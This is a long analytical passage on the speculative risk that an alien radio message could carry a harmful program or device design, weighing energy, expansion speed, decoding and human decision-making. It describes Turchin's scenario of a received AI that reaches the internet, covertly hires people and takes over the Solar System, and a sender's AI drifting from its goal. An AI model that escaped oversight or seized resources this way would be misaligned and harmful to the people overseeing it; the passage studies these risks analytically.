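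Billingham and Benford use the example of the Cosmic Call message, which a 70-metre dish in Crimea sent in 1999. An identical dish could detect the transmission from 108 light-years away by adding up four hours of signal, but adding it up erases the message. The same dish could read the message, at 100 bits a second, only from within 3 light-years, which is closer than the nearest star beyond the Sun. The power a signal needs grows as the square of the distance, so a message readable at 108 light-years would need more than a thousand times as much power as one that is only detectable there.

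Sweeping a narrow beam across a wide area also slows delivery, because each star receives the signal only briefly. One of the beacons that Benford and colleagues describe would shine on any given star for about 1.2 seconds a year. Even at a million bits a second, it would take about 800 years to deliver a one-gigabit program. To deliver it sooner, the sender would have to keep a separate beam on each target or transmit in all directions at once.

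Transmitting in all directions takes a lot of energy. Within its beam, the $13.1 billion beacon is as bright during a pulse as a transmitter that radiates 10²⁰ watts in all directions. Radiating that much power continuously would use up the energy of the dinosaur-scale projectile every 70 minutes. A slower message would need less power, because it can use a narrower band of frequencies, which lets in less noise. At 100 bits a second, the rate Turchin suggests, the band could be about ten thousand times narrower. The same energy would then last about 16 months, long enough to send the gigabit program four times to everyone in range.

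So the comparison depends on how many listeners there are and how long the sender has to wait for them. If a thousand suitable civilizations are listening now, attacking them with 16 months of broadcasting takes far less energy than launching a thousand huge projectiles. If one such civilization appears in range every million years, broadcasting for that long would take the energy of about 750,000 projectiles. A sender that watched for new civilizations and fired a projectile at each one would use much less energy, if it could see them.

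A message can also travel by ship. Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, compare radiation with a small probe that has data written into its material. A beam spreads out with distance and most of it misses the receiver, but the energy needed to launch a probe depends on its speed, not the distance it travels. They calculate that a probe at 0.1*c* could deliver about 10¹¹ bits per joule. To match that over 3,300 light-years, even an X-ray beam would need a transmitter and a receiver 27 kilometres across. The probe would take 33,000 years to arrive, and someone would have to find it. For large amounts of data over long distances, then, a malicious message may take less energy to send by probe than by signal.

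These energy requirements matter most to a sender with little energy to spare. A civilization that commands the output of a star could power any of the weapons in the table, and saving a thousandth of a second of that output would be a poor reason to choose a signal, which depends on its victims' cooperation. A much better reason would be that its ships would take too long to arrive.

### How fast civilizations can spread

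Ships travelling at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after the first signals, so a hostile message would add little. Turchin accepts that such travel between galaxies would make an attack by signal useless.

The whole frontier's speed is what matters, and it can be much lower than a single ship's. Suppose ships fly at 0.99*c* but stop every 10 light-years and spend 50 years building the next ones. Each step takes about 60 years, so the frontier advances at only a sixth of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan avoids this delay by sending probes straight to distant targets, so that two or three generations could reach every star. The frontier then moves almost as fast as the probes do.

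Astronomical observations could provide evidence of how fast civilizations actually expand. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy and last until another such civilization displaces them. The model is meant to explain why humanity looks surprisingly early. If advanced life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared somewhere grows as a high power of the time available, so most of it should appear long after today, around stars that outlive the Sun. In the model, grabby civilizations will fill the universe, which sets a deadline for species like ours because they can arise only in places grabby civilizations haven't reached.

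The model has three adjustable numbers. Hanson and colleagues estimate the exponent on time from the history of life on Earth, and take six as their middle value. They set the overall timescale by treating the present as a typical date for a grabby civilization to arise. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that nobody has seen one.

In the model, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If they spread slowly, their light would travel far ahead of them, and at least one territory would be visible from most places that were still empty, typically looking much larger than the full Moon. If they spread almost as fast as light, few observers would see one coming, because the frontier would arrive soon after its light. We see none, which makes speeds below about a third of the speed of light very unlikely under the model, and Hanson and colleagues conclude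 that the true speed is over half the speed of light. Humanity's descendants might meet such a civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

This is good evidence only if we could recognise a grabby territory. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes might be too subtle for astronomers to have noticed, in which case we can't infer the speed from the empty sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of galaxy-sized engineering does not rule out a quiet expansion by machines. Armstrong and Sandberg also think that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

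### The shell that only signals have reached

The effect of speed on the danger comes down to a simple piece of geometry. Suppose a civilization starts to expand in all directions at speed *v* and begins broadcasting at the same moment. After a time *t* its signals fill a sphere of radius *ct* and its settlements fill a smaller sphere of radius *vt*. Volume grows as the cube of the radius, so the settlements occupy a fraction (*v*/*c*)³ of the space that the signals have reached. The rest is a shell where people could receive a message but no ship has yet arrived. (This ignores the expansion of the universe and collisions with other civilizations.)

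At 0.9*c* the settled fraction is 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, which leaves 27.1 per cent for the shell.

| Speed of the frontier | Share of the signals' volume that ships have not reached | Delay between first signal and first ship, a million light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 87.5% | 1,000,000 years |
| 0.8*c* | 48.8% | 250,000 years |
| 0.9*c* | 27.1% | 111,000 years |
| 0.99*c* | 3.0% | 10,100 years |

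A faster frontier makes a given place less likely to be in the shell at a given time, but it gives much less protection to anyone already there. Even at 0.99*c*, a species a million light-years from the origin would have about 10,000 years to receive a message before the first ship arrived, about a hundred times as long as humans have had radio.

The 27.1 per cent is also not the chance that Earth is in a shell. No ships have arrived, so Earth is certainly in the shell of any expanding civilization whose signals have reached it. We don't know whether any expanding civilization is close enough for that.

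Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in a 2018 online discussion that anyone could be more than 90 per cent confident of colonization faster than 0.9*c*, because our understanding of physics and cosmology isn't good enough. Even a modest doubt of this kind makes the expected shell much larger. If someone gives a 90 per cent chance to a frontier at 0.99*c* and a 10 per cent chance to one at 0.5*c*, the expected size of the shell is 11.4 per cent of the signals' volume, almost four times the figure for 0.99*c* alone. About three quarters of that 11.4 per cent comes from the slow case.

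### When another weapon really is easier

The premise that a hostile sender has a better option than a message is most plausible if the sender is nearby, has fast ships and knows about us. A civilization 20 light-years away with ships that reach half the speed of light could have detected our early radio broadcasts and could reach us 40 years after deciding to come. Sending a message instead would save it at most 20 years, because the message would take 20 years to arrive.

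The premise is weakest for a sender that is far away, slow and unaware of us. It can't aim a projectile at a civilization it hasn't seen, and its ships may not arrive before the victim has become a rival. Turchin describes two such situations. In one, interstellar travel is impossible and many civilizations within a galaxy can influence each other only by radio. In the other, civilizations the size of galaxies lie about 100 million light-years apart and travel at 0.1 to 0.5*c*, so their signals would arrive 100 million to 900 million years before their ships.

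A civilization that doesn't know we exist could still reach us with one of the other weapons. If it sends self-copying probes to every star, they will reach Earth too. A patient sender might also accept a slow weapon. From 1,000 light-years away, a probe at 0.1*c* would arrive 9,000 years after a message sent on the same day, but it would not need anyone on Earth to build or run anything. The sender has to weigh that delay against the chance that nobody will listen to a message, or that those who do will refuse to follow its instructions.

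## How the content of a signal could do harm, step by step

The content of a message can hurt people only if astronomers record the signal in enough detail, somebody decodes it, and, in most cases, somebody runs or builds what it describes.

### Detection and sharing

Most searches wouldn't capture a message even if one arrived. *SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that searched 14 years of Arecibo telescope recordings for brief bursts of power in narrow frequency bands. It made billions of detections, but a list of frequencies and strengths contains nothing that anyone could run as a program. The averaging that Shostak describes also destroys content. However, in a 2003 Space.com report, republished as NBC News Clone's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, he made an exception for searches for laser flashes, because those searches could fairly easily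 record a long series of ones and zeros.

Astronomers will probably have shared a signal by the time they have studied it closely enough to record its content, since a second observatory has to confirm that it is real. Hippke and Learned quote an earlier version of SETI's code of conduct, which asks discoverers to make their recordings available to other scientists. In January 2026, Cooper reported that the draft revised code asked for safe handling and secure storage of the data but had no explicit rule about dangerous content.

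Secrecy might work if only one observatory received the message, and only once. But if the message repeats, anyone who knows where to point an antenna could receive it. Turchin thinks private dishes one to three metres across might be enough if the signal were strong. A sender that wants many recipients therefore only has to keep transmitting.

### Infecting a computer directly

Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, suggested at a conference in 2002 that a signal might infect the computers that analyse it. *The Ultimate Hacker* (Carrigan, 2004), the published version, compares the danger to biological contamination from space and proposes ways to decontaminate signals. The idea seemed urgent because SETI@home had been sending telescope data to millions of personal computers since 1999, as the SETI League notes. The security specialist Bruce Schneier dismissed the idea as "the most bizarre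 movie-plot threat to date" in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, a post on his blog, Schneier on Security.

Programmers objected that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory, and that nobody could guess the structure of human programming languages without having seen them. But the separation is not perfect. A program sets aside a fixed space, called a buffer, for incoming data. If the program doesn't check the length of the data, any excess spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the computer will go to next. An attacker who replaces that address with the location of the incoming data can make the computer run the data as a program.

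To do this, the attacker has to know how the program arranges its memory. In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, Leech estimated how long a distant sender would need to find the right arrangement by trial and error. He generously assumed that the sender knew a good deal about human computers, including that they use binary and eight-bit bytes, and could transmit about 10,000 bytes a second. He guessed that this still left 10⁸ possible memory layouts and 10⁹ possible addresses, or 10¹⁷ combinations. Even at only 256 bytes per attempt, sending them all would take about 80 million years.

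A correct guess would only make the computer jump to the right place. The data there must also be instructions its processor can follow. Leech guesses that perhaps 10⁸ of the possible sequences of 400 bytes would wreck the target machine. There are about 10⁹⁶³ such sequences (his figure of 10⁹⁸⁰ is too high), so a random one would work about once in 10⁹⁵⁵ attempts.

These inputs are crude, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. Hackers on Earth can attack a program without seeing its code if they can send it input and watch how it responds, but a sender light-years away sees no response, so it can't learn from its failures. The objection would be much weaker for a probe in the Solar System, which could listen to human networks and try again within hours.

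A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) pointed out that if a signal worked as a computer virus, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't extraterrestrial, because people know how our computers work and distant aliens almost certainly don't.

### Teaching people to run a program

The same commenter thinks a Trojan horse is much more plausible than a virus. The message would describe a computer the sender had designed and include a program for it. The sender wouldn't need to know anything about human machines, because the recipients would do the translation. Carrigan's second paper, *Do Potential SETI Signals Need to Be Decontaminated?* (2006), moved toward this view by suggesting that a message might contain bait to make people build a dangerous device. Turchin notes, however, that Carrigan never gave up on direct infection.

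A program is unlike most things a message can describe, because the recipients get the program itself. Edge's *Interstellar Viruses* reproduces a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that in one area, instead of sending a picture of a cat, "you can send the cat itself".

Turchin describes how such an attack might proceed. It starts with a beacon that astronomers can see from very far away, such as a star surrounded by solar collectors. A weaker transmitter near the beacon repeats the message continuously, so that listeners can start at any point and use the repeats to correct errors.

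The message begins with a primer made of pictures. The sender transmits each picture line by line, as early television did, with a marker at the end of every line and frame. Turchin expects most recipients to understand pictures because eyes evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth. The pictures show electronic parts, such as transistors and resistors, each beside its symbol. Anyone who has built a radio receiver should recognise the parts and so learn the symbols.

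The sender then uses the symbols to draw the circuit of a simple computer and transmits a program for it. A simple computer is enough because a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a short list of rules, can carry out any computation that a modern computer can, given enough time and tape. Nobody would have to build the machine, because an ordinary computer can imitate it and run the program much faster. The sender also promises a reward for running the program.

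Pictures may not be necessary. *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) shows how to teach a programming language with solved sums. A recipient who sees "1 ? 1 = 2" and "2 ? 1 = 3" can work out that the question mark means addition. Similar examples can teach comparison, storage in memory and the choice between two actions, which together are nearly enough for a complete language. The programmer Paul Fitzpatrick has designed one, Cosmic OS, that uses only four basic symbols.

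Honest senders would also have good reason to include programs. McConnell compresses a 27-megabyte photograph of the Earth to 0.4 megabytes, with some loss of detail. At 100 bits a second, that would cut the sending time from 25 days to about nine hours. But recipients couldn't guess the compression method, so the sender would have to supply a program to unpack the data. McConnell would be surprised if a real transmission contained no programs at all. If he is right, finding code in a message is weak evidence that its sender is hostile.

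### How much a message could carry

Turchin wants the whole message to repeat within a year, and calculates that 100 bits a second would deliver about one gigabit in that time. The correct figure is about 3.2 gigabits, since a year has 31.6 million seconds. The mistake understates his case, because one gigabit would take only 116 days at that rate.

Another of his mistakes makes the attack look easier than it is. He imagines senders in other galaxies making a picture with a billion stars as its dots by enclosing some of them in solar collectors, and he puts the picture's capacity at around one gigabyte. But a billion stars that are each either covered or uncovered can hold only a billion bits, an eighth of a gigabyte. A full gigabyte would require eight billion stars, or a billion stars each dimmed to one of 256 distinguishable levels.

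| Content | Size | Time at 100 bits a second | Time at 100,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Arecibo message of 1974 | 1,679 bits | 17 seconds | Under a second |
| Human genome, by Carrigan's estimate of its information content | 0.05 gigabytes | 46 days | 67 minutes |
| Turchin's example of a message | 1 gigabit | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| Desktop operating system, by Carrigan's estimate | 1 gigabyte | 2.5 years | 22 hours |
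| AI model with a trillion parameters of one byte each | 1,000 gigabytes | 2,500 years | 2.5 years |

Leech accepts the faster rate as possible between two Arecibo-sized antennas, with a powerful transmitter and a sender within a few dozen light-years. With the same equipment, a signal a thousand times slower would reach about 32 times as far, or roughly a thousand light-years. Most of the galaxy is farther away than that, and senders there would need far more power or much larger antennas.

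A large modern AI model would therefore take a very long time to send at Turchin's rate. He avoids the problem by supposing that the program is a "seed AI", small enough to transmit and able to learn and improve itself once running. Nobody knows how small such a program could be. The human genome is some evidence that a compact set of instructions can lead to intelligence, but it works only inside a living cell, and the person it produces needs years of experience.

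### Whether anyone would understand it

All of this assumes people could decode the message. Shostak expects a real one to be about as intelligible to us as a digital television signal would have been to the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. The comparison fits a signal we overhear, because Marconi would have had no description of the format, but it is less convincing for a message whose sender wants strangers to read it and has included a primer.

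In *Mathematical SETIbacks*, Whyte questions whether even a mathematical primer would work. She is writing about aliens who receive our messages, but we would face the same difficulty with theirs. The Arecibo message has 1,679 bits because 1,679 is the product of two prime numbers, 23 and 73. The bits form a picture when arranged in 73 rows of 23, but nonsense in 23 rows of 73. The designers hoped the primes would lead recipients to the right arrangement.

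Whyte argues that another civilization might have a concept of prime number that differs from ours. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann said that a concept has "open texture" if its meaning leaves some possible case undecided, so that people eventually have to choose. Euclid's definition of a prime number didn't settle whether 1 is prime. Mathematicians later excluded it, mainly because this makes important theorems neater, and the modern definition became universal only in the early twentieth century. Mathematicians in another civilization may have faced other choices and decided them differently, and could then miss the clue.

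This probably wouldn't protect us from a picture. A computer could ignore the primes and try every possible row length in a moment. Cowing (2024), in *Decoding Geometric Properties in Non-Random Data from First Information-Theoretic Principles*, describes research on recovering a picture's layout from the data alone. The wrong layout scrambles the picture in the Arecibo message and may make it look more random, so a receiver could compare layouts by how random they look.

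Working out what a picture means is harder. Whyte points out that only someone who already knew such drawings would recognise the human figure and the telescope in the Arecibo message. She also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that we understand a language by seeing how its speakers behave, which we can't do from a fixed set of pictures.

That objection counts more against the promised reward than against the program. Recipients can test their understanding of addition on the next sum, but they have no similar test for an offer to cure their diseases. They could run a program correctly without knowing its purpose. Once running, it could respond to them, giving them some of the back-and-forth that a fixed message lacks.

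Even so, a complicated payload gives the recipients more chances to go wrong. A picture is still readable with one wrong dot, but one misunderstood instruction can stop a program from working. Error-correcting codes can't prevent such misunderstandings, because they only repair damage to the signal. If an attack depended on five stages of decoding and each had an 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

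### Why nobody can certify a complex message

Hippke and Learned argue that people who managed to decode a program could never be certain it was safe to run. They make an exception for plain text and simple images, which people can print and study on paper. A message like that could do harm only through its meaning.

A longer message might include large diagrams, algorithms or compressed data. Decompressing the data could take billions of steps, too many to do by hand, so a computer would have to follow the sender's instructions before anyone had seen the content. Even software that only displays a document may run code. Hippke and Learned give the example of TeX, a complete programming language that mathematicians use to print equations.

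The TeX example is weaker than it may seem, because a language that can express any computation doesn't automatically have access to files or networks. The recipients decide what the program can reach. But Leech's reassuring numbers no longer apply once people choose to run the program. Unlike the distant sender, which can't see how its attempts turn out, a program running on Earth may be able to test its surroundings and adapt.

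Inspecting the program first would help, but inspection has a limit. By Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program would ever print the design of a certain bomb. For any program, we could write a new one that runs the original with its output hidden, then prints the design if the original finishes. The checker's answer about the new program would reveal whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

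Despite the theorem, programmers can prove things about a particular program if its code is simple enough. Cautious recipients could refuse to run whatever they couldn't verify, though they would then reject many harmless programs. A friendly sender that understood the problem could keep its programs short and clear. The commenter on Centauri Dreams expects benevolent messages to be relatively simple for this reason. Carrigan likewise thought that a message of less than a hundred kilobytes would need few precautions, but that a large one could easily have a hidden purpose.

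People could know exactly what a program computes and still not know whether it is dangerous. It might print a correct and useful chemistry textbook that someone then uses to make a poison. Hippke and Learned also doubt that isolating the computer would contain a dangerous program indefinitely, since people would have to interact with the program to learn anything.

### Persuading people to act

Turchin describes several kinds of bait. The sender might offer an AI that would solve medical and energy problems, or promise power over everyone else to whoever ran the program first. It might warn of an enemy and invite humanity to join an alliance for protection, or say that a new receiver would give access to a galactic library. He accepts that any of these offers could be sincere, which is partly why they would be tempting.

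Countries might run the program largely because of rivalry. If one country had the message, others would fear that it was about to gain a decisive advantage, and they might not believe its promises not to run the program. Each could then decide to run it to avoid coming second, even if none of them trusted the sender.

In Turchin's scenario, the program turns out to be a powerful AI that gets access to the internet. It earns money and hires people who don't know what they are working for, until it controls enough equipment to do without them. It then uses the material of the Solar System to transmit copies of the original message. Turchin expects messages that copy themselves to be the most common kind. This could happen only if the program were far more capable than the people watching it and they let it reach the outside world.

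A message could also do harm without any AI if it contained instructions for a destructive device. Turchin imagines a message with instructions for obtaining a new source of energy by quickly compressing 10 kilograms of plutonium, which would have consequences for the whole planet. Physics is the same everywhere, so a sender could write such instructions without knowing anything about Earth. The recipe for a human virus in *Pluribus* is harder to explain because a virus has to suit its host's biology. Cooper notes that viruses that infect humans often don't affect dogs.

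Devices are easier to stop than programs. Someone building a device would need materials, money and a staff, some of whom might work out what it would do. Almost no one outside a few governments could get ten kilograms of plutonium, but one person with a computer may be able to run a program.

### When many people hold the message

Public access to the message would help with decoding. McConnell expects that individuals with no connection to SETI could make important contributions, as individuals have in the design of programming languages. But avoiding harm would then depend on everyone who held the message refraining from running the program.

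Suppose 5,000 groups have a working copy, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of running it. The chance that a given group doesn't run it is 0.999, so the chance that nobody does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The chance that at least one group runs it is about 99 per cent. With 100 groups it would be 9.5 per cent, and with 700 about half. To keep the risk below 1 per cent with 5,000 groups, each group's chance of running it would have to be no more than about two in a million.

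The groups needn't be reckless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone and each relies on their own judgment of whether it would do good. The action happens if even one of them is optimistic enough, so it will happen too often. If the groups' errors of judgment follow a bell curve, a 0.1 per cent chance corresponds to an error of about three standard deviations, and about five of 5,000 groups would make one that large.

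The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently, which is probably not quite true, because they would read the same warnings and talk to one another. If a warning had an even chance of convincing them all, the chance that somebody ran the program would fall to about 50 per cent. But Turchin expects that among tens of thousands of people, somebody would run it out of curiosity, even without a promised reward.

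Somebody could also run the program without causing a catastrophe. If only one decoded program in a hundred could do serious damage, a 99 per cent chance that somebody runs it would mean about a 1 per cent chance of serious damage. With many recipients, it is very hard to rely on restraint, but the program itself is no more dangerous.

### Harm that nobody intended

A friendly message could lead to disaster by the same steps. In one scenario from Baum and colleagues, people turn a description of alien biology into a disease, either by accident or on purpose. If they do it on purpose, the hostile intent is human, so knowing that the sender meant well would not protect us.

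Instructions that are safe for the sender might also be unsafe here. A machine designed for a planet without oxygen in its air could catch fire on Earth, even if the recipients copied the plans perfectly. A sender that didn't know about Earth's atmosphere couldn't warn them.

The sender could have lost control of its own technology. Baum and colleagues suggest that a kind civilization might accidentally release an AI that destroys other civilizations while pursuing some goal of its own. In Turchin's version, which travels by signal, a program is meant only to study other civilizations and report back, but it changes over time until it consumes its hosts to make more copies of itself. The receivers might be dealing with a program that its makers would have wanted to stop.

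Some harm would require no program or device. Hippke and Learned think a long text could demoralize its readers, and they mention an old debate about whether the Bible destroyed the Roman Empire. Baum and colleagues suggest that a civilization that knew about us and wanted to avoid demoralizing us might reveal itself gradually. A sender broadcasting to unknown listeners couldn't take that precaution, because it wouldn't know how they were reacting.

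## What kind of sender we would be likely to hear from

The civilizations we are most likely to detect may be quite unlike the typical one, because some are much easier to detect than others. Astronomers have often encountered this selection effect. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, points out that giant stars are bright enough to see from far away, so they make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye but less than 1 per cent of all stars. The first planets that astronomers confirmed beyond the Solar System orbit a pulsar, the spinning remnant of a dead star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known beyond the Solar System by December 2025 orbited pulsars.

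Whether we detect a sender depends on its timing as well as its brightness, because signals take so long to arrive. *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability* (Balbi, 2017) finds that the share of civilizations we could have evidence of depends strongly on when they arise and how long they last. We are therefore more likely to hear from senders that transmit powerfully or for a long time. People disagree about what kind of civilization would do that and whether it would be dangerous.

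### Messages that make their receivers repeat them

Turchin bases his view that self-copying messages will be the most common kind on how much civilizations transmit. He estimates that humanity spends less than a million dollars on deliberate transmissions, about a hundred-millionth of its resources, and doubts that more advanced civilizations would spend a much larger share. A civilization taken over by a self-copying program would use most of its energy to send the program on. He concludes that an infected civilization would produce about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If the galaxy contained one infected civilization and ten million healthy ones, a signal would be as likely to come from the infected one as from all the others together.

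Given his inputs, ten million is a cautious figure, because it requires the infected civilization to spend only a tenth of its resources on signals. Distance does not weaken the result either, because a transmitter ten million times as powerful has about 3,000 times the range, which in the flat disk of the galaxy brings about ten million times as many stars within reach.

The estimate for healthy civilizations is much less secure, since it comes from one species that has barely begun to transmit. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov, in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, expects advanced civilizations to transmit as much as they can. He thinks science will eventually yield fewer discoveries, and civilizations will then depend on one another's messages for new knowledge. They would also relay the messages they received, so a single transmission might describe millions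 of societies. If healthy civilizations used 1 per cent of their resources for signals and infected ones used 10 per cent, Turchin's ratio would fall from ten million to ten. One infected civilization among ten million healthy ones would then send only about one signal in a million.

Panov's archives would be self-copying messages too, because receivers would pass them on willingly. A message can therefore spread widely without being harmful. Turchin himself thinks messages that destroy their receivers' planet should be rare, since nobody would be left to repeat them. But Panov expects friendly civilizations to have limited energy and aim narrow beams at single stars, which would make them hard to find. A program that had taken over a whole planetary system could send a much stronger signal.

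Turchin's ratio also does not establish whether any infected civilization exists. He argues that one release anywhere within several billion light-years would be enough, because the message would then spread by itself. That is true only if each infected civilization infects more than one other on average. Suppose a new civilization appears within range every 10,000 years and is vulnerable for only a few decades, between building radio telescopes and building its own powerful AI. A program that transmits continuously for a million years will reach a hundred of them. The outbreak will grow if more than one in a hundred decodes the program, runs it and loses control of it. Otherwise, the outbreak will tend to die out.

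People have made the same "one is enough" argument about spacecraft. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts the reasoning that if even one civilization had sent out self-copying probes, the probes should have reached every star by now. Nobody has found one here. Perhaps nobody ever launched any, or the process is harder to start and sustain than it sounds. Either explanation could also apply to messages.

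The lack of signals is a more direct problem. Turchin calculates that if civilizations are about 100 million light-years apart and the first arose 5 billion years ago, a message could have gone through 50 rounds of copying. He expects selection to favour strong signals, so we might see many from different sources, but he concedes that "this is not currently happening".

A message that needs receivers has to be found, so the fact that we have heard nothing is stronger evidence against it than against a faint, harmless transmission. Suppose we thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a self-copying message was reaching Earth, and a 90 per cent chance that astronomers would have noticed such a message by now. Having heard nothing would lower the 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of detection would be reasonable for the bright beacons that Turchin describes, which ordinary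 astronomy might reveal, but much too high for a radio signal without one.

An attacker might have a reason to keep its signal faint. If a powerful message had arrived in the early 1930s, when Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from space, people would have had decades to study it before anyone had a computer that could run it. A message that only large telescopes could detect would give its receivers less time to study it first. But explaining the silence this way adds an assumption, and it undermines the original argument, which depended on infected civilizations sending strong signals.

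### Civilizations in collapse

Kipping's Eschatian hypothesis, named from the Greek for "last", proposes that the first civilization we detect will probably be unusually loud, and may be in a brief, unstable or even final phase. He suggests that humanity would appear brightest to a distant observer during a global nuclear war.

He supports the idea with a simple model. A fraction *f* of civilizations become loud for a fraction *t* of their lives, and the rest stay quiet throughout. A source with luminosity *L* is detectable out to a distance proportional to the square root of *L*, and so within a volume proportional to *L*^(3/2). If loud phases are rare, the ratio of loud to quiet civilizations among those we could detect is approximately

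*N*(loud)/*N*(quiet) = *f* × *t* × (*L*(loud)/*L*(quiet))^(3/2)

If *f* × *t* is one in a million, we will detect more loud civilizations than quiet ones when the loud ones are more than 10,000 times as bright.

Energy limits how bright they can be. A civilization that releases a fraction α of its lifetime energy during the loud phase is brighter than a quiet one by a factor of α/*t*. Putting this into the formula gives

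*N*(loud)/*N*(quiet) = *f* × α^(3/2) / *t*^(1/2)

Kipping gives the example of civilizations that last 10,000 years and are loud for a millionth of that time, or about four days. If all of them have such a phase, each has to release at least 1 per cent of its lifetime energy in those four days for loud detections to dominate. If only one in a hundred becomes loud, each loud one has to release about 22 per cent. If fewer than one in a thousand do, even releasing all their energy would not be enough.

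A nuclear war would fall far short of this. The world's nuclear weapons contain roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in 16 days. One per cent of the energy used over 10,000 years is a century's worth, more than 2,000 times as much. A war might still stand out at wavelengths where a quiet civilization emits almost nothing, such as X-rays. The model shows that rare, loud events could dominate detections, but we can't use it to determine whether real civilizations are loud enough.

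It also applies to any sign of technology, including the flash of a war, which contains no message. At 100 bits a second, a four-day transmission would carry about 35 megabits, a small fraction of the gigabit Turchin has in mind. So if the first thing we detect is a brief outburst, its content is unlikely to be dangerous. A large message that anyone can read is more likely to come from a sender that has been repeating it for a long time.

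But a collapsing civilization might have longer than four days. Felton (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, a news article about the paper, quotes Kipping's suggestion that a species facing its end might send messages as a last resort, since it would no longer have any reason to fear attack. It might want to be remembered or to survive. Turchin mentions survival as a motive, citing an estimate by Carrigan that a person's memories amount to about 2.5 gigabytes. At 100,000 bits a second, a civilization with ten years left could transmit nearly 1,600 people's memories. It need not wish us harm, but it would want someone's computers to run them on.

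### Whether long survival makes a civilization peaceful

Five years before Kipping proposed the Eschatian hypothesis, he, Frank and Scharf argued in *Contact Inequality* (2020) that our first contact would probably be with an old civilization. They compared civilizations to trees in an ancient forest. Perhaps 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow there live for more than 1,000 years, but those trees could make up 10 per cent of the ones standing on any given day.

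Kipping and colleagues model a population in which most civilizations are short-lived and the chance of detecting one is proportional to how long it lasts. The civilizations we detect are then on average twice as old as the population as a whole, and the oldest 1 per cent account for about four times their share of first contacts. The first one we meet will probably be older than us if the average lifetime could be more than about 2.7 times as long as humanity has been detectable. Kipping and colleagues accept that the conclusion would reverse if civilizations became so hard to detect as they aged that the long-lived ones were less likely to be found overall.

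The two papers are compatible, because brief loud phases can dominate detections only if they are bright enough to outweigh all the time that other civilizations spend quiet. If old civilizations are peaceful, as Sagan believed, the bias toward age is good news. According to Cato Unbound's summary of his view, species that did not overcome their aggression would wipe themselves out once they had powerful weapons. In an essay that Centauri Dreams quotes, the physicist Paul Davies similarly argued that a truly warlike species would have destroyed itself long ago or already taken over the galaxy.

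Panov gives the fullest account of how this might happen. He argues that technological civilizations pass through a severe crisis, which on Earth falls roughly in the first half of the twenty-first century, and that to survive it they must restrain aggression, limit consumption, cooperate across the planet and protect their environment. He draws on Akop Nazaretyan's claim that cultural restraints have grown along with the power of weapons throughout human history, so that bloodshed per person has fallen. Panov calls extending such restraints beyond the home planet "exo-humanism". He cites as early signs the sterilization of spacecraft bound for Mars and NASA's decision in 2003 to destroy the Galileo probe in Jupiter's atmosphere so it could not contaminate the moon Europa.

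Baum and colleagues also argue that if rapid growth cannot continue indefinitely, the civilizations that last will be those that learned to use resources sustainably, and they may not need Earth's. But Baum and colleagues say a civilization that expands as fast as it sustainably can might still destroy us.

These arguments give some reason to expect surviving civilizations to be less aggressive, but mostly toward their own kind. According to a passage that Quotewise attributes to Sagan, long-lived civilizations have probably "learned to live with themselves and others". But their survival is evidence only about how they live with themselves, unless they have also had to get along with others. Turchin compares a civilization to a fox, whose cells cooperate perfectly while the fox hunts mice. He also thinks people sterilize Mars probes mainly to protect future research rather than any Martians.

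Panov's definition of "humanism" leaves room for this reply, because it covers any cultural restriction on destructive technology, including laws and punishments. A society may need these to avoid destroying itself, but it would face no such danger from mistreating a weak species hundreds of light-years away. Similarly, people may manage a forest carefully so that they can keep using it, but that gives them no reason to spare someone else's. Panov would answer that a thoroughly humane society could not behave so differently abroad. That may be right, but human empires have often treated people abroad worse than people at home.

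The other common reply is that one exception is enough, but this matters most if aggressive survivors also transmit more than peaceful ones. Suppose that half of a thousand young civilizations are aggressive, and that 20 per cent of the peaceful ones survive but only 1 per cent of the aggressive ones. That leaves 100 peaceful civilizations and five aggressive ones. If all of them transmit equally, Sagan's filter has cut the aggressive share of signals from half to about one in 21. But if each aggressive survivor sends a thousand times as many signals as a peaceful one, 98 per cent of signals come from the five. Sustainable civilizations may well be quiet. Baum and colleagues suggest that some would be content at home, or would find that interstellar messages take too many resources.

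A friendly message might not look reassuring either. Panov expects an archive to be enormous and to consist mostly of history, art, religion and biology. Hippke and Learned's warning about complex messages would fully apply to such an archive, so we couldn't treat size and complexity as signs of bad intent.

### Selection against conspicuous species

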